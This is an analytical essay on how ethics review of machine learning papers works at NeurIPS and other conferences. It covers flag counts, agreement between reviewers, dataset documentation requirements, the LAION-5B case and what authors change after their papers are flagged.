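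NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Some technical reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them or found the results badly presented, so the lower acceptance rate does not show that a flag harms a paper's chances. Authors also withdrew flagged papers more often (29% compared with 20%).

Authors answered 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%) in the chairs' count, compared with 58% of the public reviews that Liu and colleagues studied. The public sample therefore makes authors look more responsive than they were, perhaps because those who expected a rejection saw little point in replying.

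Technical reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms connected with surveillance and with generating faces or voices, and found more cases. They recommended running such searches early in future. The 2022 chairs searched for similar terms, but this method can only catch kinds of problems that someone already knows to look for.

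### How often two judges agreed

According to the 2021 chairs, their biggest difficulty was choosing which papers to flag. Almost every submission had at least three technical reviewers, but only eight papers were flagged by more than one.

An experiment that year allows a stricter test of agreement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues duplicated a random tenth of submissions and gave the copies to two separate committees that did not know about each other (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Of the 882 papers still under review when authors saw their first reviews, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three flagged by both.

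If both committees had flagged papers at random, they would have flagged about 0.6 of a paper in common on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and three or more only about 2% of the time. The committees were therefore responding to something in the papers. Even so, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Because these numbers are small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 32%.

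Ethics reviewers agreed more often once a paper reached them. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one ethics reviewer found no issue in 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, and that the other reviewer disagreed in 42% of those cases. Multiplying these out gives three groups:

- 39% of papers had two ethics reviewers who both saw an issue.
- 35% had two who both saw none.
- 26% had a split.

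Beygelzimer and colleagues measured the consistency of acceptance decisions by comparing the actual rate of disagreement with the rate expected by chance. The same calculation for ethics flags and ethics reviews gives the following:

| Judgement in 2021 | Disagreement | Expected by chance | Reduction from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two committees on whether to flag | 4.4% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Two committees on whether to accept | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% |
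| Two ethics reviewers on whether there is an issue | 26% | 50% | 49% |

The two committees disagreed about flags on only 4.4% of papers, because few papers were flagged. Compared with chance, they agreed much less on flags than on acceptance. Acceptance decisions are also known to be noisy, since one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The two lists of flagged papers had three papers in common. If they had shared five, disagreement would still have been only about 20% lower than expected by chance.

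The ethics reviewers' figure looks better than the one for acceptance, but the two are not quite comparable, because the two committees worked separately by design, whereas two ethics reviewers on the same paper may have been able to read each other's comments.

Mistaken flags explain some of the disagreement between committees, but probably not most of it. If the 39% figure also holds for the 23 papers the first committee flagged, about nine had an issue that two ethics reviewers would both have recognised. The second committee flagged at most three of those nine. The estimate is rough, and a flag may make ethics reviewers more likely to see a problem, but it suggests that technical reviewers missed most of the clear cases.

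Ethics reviewers were less consistent about whether authors had dealt with an issue. In 82% of papers with two reviews, at least one reviewer marked the issue as unacknowledged, and in 43% of those cases the other thought the authors had acknowledged it adequately. But in 35% of papers, both reviewers found no issue at all. These percentages add up to 117%, so in at least 17% of papers a reviewer faulted the authors for not acknowledging an issue that both reviewers said did not exist. Some reviewers had probably misunderstood the form.

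Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. In most cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, which matches the NeurIPS figures. They chose the 25 papers to cover different kinds of case, so the pattern may not hold for all flagged papers.

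### The counts for 2022 and 2023

The two later reports by ethics review chairs contain different totals for papers flagged in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track. In its report on the 2023 review, NeurIPS (2023) put the 2022 figures at 362 and 112, without explaining the change. Both versions are below, with rates calculated from the counts.

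| | 2021 | 2022, as reported that year | 2022, as reported in 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track: flagged | 265 | 419 | 362 | 395 |
| Main track: submissions | 9,122 | 10,411 | 10,411 | 12,345 |
| Main track: rate | 2.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Datasets: flagged | 10 | 81 | 112 | 107 |
| Datasets: submissions | not given | 447 | 447 | 976 |
| Datasets: rate | not given | 18.1% | 25.1% | 11.0% |

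In the 2022 main track, 115 papers had a flag but no stated area of concern, and the form gave technical reviewers no space to explain their flags. The chairs checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

Flags in the Datasets and Benchmarks track were more often justified. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged papers. Those 31 made up about 7% of the track's submissions. They rated the issues as minor in two papers and serious in 25. The other four papers had issues severe enough for the ethics review chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, leaving the final decision to the track's chairs. Many of the concerns were about consent, privacy and data copied from the web. The chairs decided not to require approval from an institutional review board, because access to such boards varies widely between countries.

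The 2023 chairs took the lower flag rates as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They were especially pleased that fewer dataset papers had been flagged even though submissions to that track had more than doubled. They counted 107 flagged papers, down from 112 in 2022, but the 2022 chairs had counted 81 for that year, which would make 107 an increase. The track's flag rate fell on either count.

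In the main track, a change to the form may explain the fall in the flag rate. From 2023, technical reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. Without the flags that named no area, the 2022 rate drops to 2.7% or 2.9%, depending on which report is right, and the 2023 rate of 3.2% is an increase. The evidence for better behaviour in the main track is therefore weak.

The same change affects the figures for particular concerns. NeurIPS reported that the share of flagged main-track papers flagged for discrimination, bias and fairness nearly tripled, from 13.0% in 2022 to 33.7% in 2023. But the 2023 count was 122 of 395 papers, or 30.9%; the published percentage appears to divide by the 362 papers flagged in 2022. Also, 80 of the 2022 papers had no area of concern recorded, and reviewers had ticked "I don't know" for another 38. Without those papers, the share rose from roughly 19% to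 31%, which is a substantial increase but much less than a tripling.

NeurIPS does not appear to have published flag counts since then. NeurIPS (2024) gave none in that year's call for ethics reviewers, and the chairs gave none in the 2026 call. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 21,575 main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances, but no figures for ethics review. At the 2023 rate, about 690 of those submissions would have been flagged.

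Outsiders cannot count the flagged papers at NeurIPS, because the conference makes rejected papers public only if their authors agree. ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, so Nishi and colleagues could count the flags there. They found 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

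## Has ethics review changed research, and who else has adopted it?

The clearest changes since 2020 are in how researchers document datasets. When NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, it required authors to describe a new dataset and its intended uses, link to the data, and say how they would host, license and maintain it. It recommended but did not require particular formats, such as a datasheet, a standard list of questions about where data came from and what it contains. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for spotting unexpected objects in images, reproduces the datasheet questions with its authors' answers.

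NeurIPS has since turned more of its advice into submission requirements. The table below draws on those questions, a later version of them in *Spawrious* (2023), a short history in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) and the 2026 reviewing guidelines.

| Year | New conditions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Description, intended uses, links to the data, plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance | A standard format such as a datasheet |
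| 2022 | An explicit, valid licence | |
| 2023 | Disclosure of any use of large language models | A Creative Commons licence, an open and widely used data format |
| 2025 | Metadata in a standard structure | |
| 2026 | A valid Croissant file, access for reviewers without a personal request, code for reusable tools | Code for analytical papers |

In 2026, NeurIPS rejected submissions before review if they clearly lacked a valid Croissant file, which describes a dataset in a format that software can read. Authors also had to fill in "Responsible AI" fields about the data's limitations, known biases, personal information, intended uses and social impact. Software checked that these fields existed, and NeurIPS asked reviewers to judge whether the answers were adequate. Authors could fix small gaps during the discussion period, but empty or placeholder text could get a paper rejected without review.

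In *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs justified the stricter rules mainly on grounds of quality, though ethics was also part of the motive. They wanted datasets to be useful and accessible at publication and to stay that way.

Most authors comply. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the track in 2025 (86%) had a Croissant file that software could retrieve. Nearly all the others had no public dataset, and of the 425 papers that linked to one, 423 had the file.

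It is harder to tell whether the rules made authors more candid about ethical problems. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from the track's first three years with papers in data journals. Authors discussed social concerns in 58% of the NeurIPS papers and 12% of the journal papers, and limits on how far the data generalise in 65% and 8%. Some of this gap probably comes from the study's criteria, which the researchers based on the documentation frameworks that NeurIPS recommends. The comparison also can't show what machine learning authors would have written without the rules.

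### LAION-5B

A well-documented dataset can still contain terrible material. LAION-5B is a collection of 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions, which the nonprofit LAION assembled for training image models. In 2022, NeurIPS published the paper about it, *LAION-5B*, in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, with a long datasheet. In the datasheet, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) reported that the NeurIPS ethics review had found no serious ethical issues.

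Schuhmann and colleagues used an image-recognition model to filter out illegal content. They tagged offensive images but left them in so that other researchers could study how to curate such data. They advised using the dataset only for academic research, and argued that its openness let outsiders audit it.

In December 2023, outside researchers reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION's dataset (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the number at over a thousand. LAION (2023) pointed out that it distributed links, not images, but it took its datasets down (Fortune, 2023).

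LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It worked with child-protection organisations to compare the dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and web addresses, so nobody had to look at the images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) says LAION removed 2,236 links as a result. LAION mixed the bad links with tens of millions of harmless ones in its published lists of changes to avoid giving anyone a directory of abuse images.

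The 2,236 links were about one in 2.6 million, so an ethics reviewer could not have found them by browsing. A reviewer could have asked whether the authors had checked the links against child-protection organisations' lists, which is how LAION later found them. According to the paper, the filter for illegal content relied on an image-recognition model, which was a reason to ask. But the reviewer would have needed to know how such material is normally detected.

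Rejecting the paper would also have come too late to stop people from using the data. Schuhmann and colleagues mention that the image generator Stable Diffusion had already been trained on parts of LAION-5B. LAION could withdraw the dataset in 2023, but not the copies and models that others had made from it.

### What authors change after a flag

The best evidence on whether ethics flags change research comes from ICLR's public reviews. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with at least one ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a publication database for later versions of those papers, ranked candidates by similarity, and read the best matches to check that they came from the same project. They found 446 resubmissions.

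For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions:

| What changed | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 76 papers (17%), authors changed their procedures (including consent, oversight and access to data) or their methods (including the data, models and experiments). For example, they removed identifying information, added a safety evaluation or got approval from an institutional review board.

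Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. They also interviewed three authors. One, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the abstract and introduction but kept the methods and results almost unchanged. Another accepted some criticisms as fair but saw review as "really about an editorial process".

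The 17% figure could overstate the effect of flags, because many authors improve their methods between submissions anyway and there is no comparison group of unflagged papers. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two versions doesn't show why authors changed something, and three interviews (out of 25 invitations) are too few to establish the reasons.

But the figure could also be too low. The researchers traced only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. If some authors dropped a project because of the flag, that would be a large effect, and the study would miss it. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes while reviewers still had some influence.

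Some flags were probably mistaken, too. At NeurIPS in 2021, both reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. If that rate applied here, around 290 of the 446 papers would have had a real issue, and 76 changes would be 26% of those, still a minority. The flags in the study came from ordinary reviewers, and the study doesn't separate the papers that went on to an ethics reviewer from those that did not.

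I think the bigger question is what should count as a response. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether flags redirect research, so they did not count new wording. But most of the public NeurIPS ethics reviews from 2021 asked authors to add material, often just a discussion of some risk, so an author who adds it has done what the reviewer wanted. If new wording counts, 51% of the resubmissions showed some response to the concern. That is a reasonable result if the process is meant to make papers more candid, but a poor one if it is meant to change what researchers do.

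Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about earlier ethics flags. Authors would give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then look at the issue, but the ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or where it took place.

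That secrecy matters because NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, in case they discover who wrote it (NeurIPS, 2026). The proposal would make it harder for authors to avoid a valid concern by submitting to another conference. Mistaken flags would also carry over to later submissions, although authors could contest them. Since a second committee at NeurIPS usually did not flag the papers that the first had flagged, conferences would need to check an earlier flag before relying on it.

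### How other conferences do it

Many conferences now have some form of ethics review, and almost all of them depend on an ordinary reviewer noticing a problem. They differ more in who examines it:

| Conference | Who raises the concern | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Technical reviewer or area chair | Ethics reviewers | Program chairs |
| NAACL 2021 | Technical reviewer | Ethics reviewers and ethics chairs | Track chairs |
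| ACL 2024 | Reviewer or action editor | Ethics reviewer and ethics chair | Conference organisers |
| FAccT 2025 | Reviewer or area chair | No separate committee | Program chairs |
| IEEE S&P, NDSS, USENIX Security | Reviewer | Research ethics committee | Program chairs |

ACL and NAACL are conferences on language technology run by the Association for Computational Linguistics and its North American chapter. FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The last row covers three of the four leading computer security conferences. At the fourth, ACM CCS, track chairs handle ethical concerns themselves.

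The language conferences put more effort into screening flags before anyone writes an ethics review. NAACL (2021) reports that reviewers flagged 156 papers across three tracks that year, and the ethics chairs cut this to 113, mostly by removing flags without a written reason. Two reviewers from outside the authors' country then read each paper. For the 30 papers that still had a good chance of acceptance, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions, and rejecting four on ethical grounds.

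By 2024 the screening was much stricter. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records 391 flagged papers, of which only 75 needed a full ethics review. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) says this was because a "huge majority" of flags came with no justification and many others were for a missing ethics section, which was optional. The guidelines also tell reviewers not to flag a paper just because it uses human annotators or deals with a sensitive subject.

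The screening seems to have worked, since only one of the 56 papers that received a verdict in 2024 had no ethical issues. Another 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and the committee wanted to reject four. About 20 other papers had already been withdrawn or rejected for other reasons. NeurIPS's ethics reviewers in 2021 spent far more of their time on papers with no ethical issues.

A serious ethics verdict also seems to affect whether authors commit a paper to ACL. They first get reviews from a shared pool, then decide whether to commit the paper to a particular conference. They committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues to ACL, but only seven of the 26 or 27 with major issues (the report gives both totals). Authors may have held papers back to fix the problems, or the papers may have had worse technical reviews. ACL accepted three of the seven, so a major ethical issue did not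 rule out publication.

FAccT has a simpler system, perhaps because its reviewers already work on ethical questions. FAccT (2025) reports that 45 of 812 submissions were flagged, most often because a study of human subjects did not mention approval from an ethics committee. A program chair looked at each flagged submission. The chairs recommended that future reviewers put ethical concerns directly in their reviews so that authors could respond.

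Security researchers have had the fiercest arguments, since their work can involve attacking real systems. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them about ethics at the four leading security conferences. One recalled a paper that was rejected on ethical grounds at one of these conferences and accepted at another. This is only one person's account, but it is what we would expect if reviewers often disagree.

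In 2025, USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for every paper, going further than NeurIPS did in 2020. The requirement surprised many authors. In the first cycle, more than 20% of submissions were rejected, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of the interviewees said that writing such sections helped them reflect. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one NeurIPS adopted after trouble with compulsory statements.

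### How much of this came from NeurIPS?

The strongest sign of direct influence is the 2026 review form of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The form has an ethics flag and names six areas of concern, all of which were on the NeurIPS list in 2022 in almost the same words.

Elsewhere the influence is less clear. The Association for Computational Linguistics started at about the same time as NeurIPS, adopting a code of ethics in March 2020 and using it at a conference that year. Security researchers linked their ethics committees partly to a scandal in their own field. In 2021, IEEE S&P accepted a paper whose authors had sent deliberately flawed code to developers of the Linux operating system without their consent. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned that paper, but one of them called it only "a catalyst".

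Luccioni and colleagues, the 2022 ethics review chairs, wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched similar reviews, "citing the NeurIPS ethics review process as an impetus". They gave no documents or quotations to support this. The claim is plausible, since many researchers at all three submit papers to NeurIPS. But an impetus need not be the main cause, and DeepMind could also have influenced NeurIPS, since the ethics advisor for the 2020 pilot came from there.

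NeurIPS has also had a small influence on teaching. In the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment*, students review a published machine learning paper from which the instructors removed all discussion of ethics. They can then compare their work with the official NeurIPS reviews. As examples, the instructors point them to the public ethics reviews of two 2021 papers, *Exploring Forensic Dental Identification with Deep Learning* and *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*.

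### Is publication too late?

Unlike the NeurIPS process, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before researchers receive their funding, when they can still change their question, data or partners. Applicants to a participating grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the risks and plans with them, and the university does not release the money until they have completed the process.

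An institutional review board also acts early, but its job is to protect the people who take part in a study. A board may never review a project that uses no human subjects, even if the finished system could harm millions of people. Stanford's panel and the NeurIPS ethics reviewers can both consider that wider harm. Some of the security researchers also thought boards often lacked technical expertise.

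The case for earlier review is strong when the problem is how researchers got their data. As the NAACL chairs noted, an ethics section cannot remedy a study's use of data collected in violation of people's privacy. Nishi and colleagues make the same point about experiments, most of which are finished by the time reviewers see a paper. They want conferences to require a short ethics submission before authors can submit the full paper.

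Reviewing projects early would take a lot of work, because many that passed would never become papers. Some junior security researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee about their ideas, but at least four senior ones thought there weren't enough people to staff one. Two senior interviewees recalled that such a service had once existed and closed for lack of interest. A voluntary service might also miss the authors who most need advice, because they might not have thought about ethics at all. A compulsory review like Stanford's avoids this problem, but a conference can't enforce one by withholding researchers' funding.

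Late review can still prevent some harm. Authors can restrict access to a dataset, warn a company about a security flaw before publishing it, or drop an experiment. Reviewers at this stage also know what the researchers built, while a funding panel has to guess. If researchers expect to face questions at publication, they may plan the next project differently. Hecht and colleagues were counting on this effect in 2018, but a study that follows the same paper from one submission to the next can't detect it.

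For large datasets, the release often matters more than the grant or the paper. LAION-5B was already in use when its paper came out. An ethics review at NeurIPS could have improved the dataset's description and perhaps prompted a better search for illegal images, but only a check of the links before LAION first published them could have kept those images out of the models trained on the dataset.
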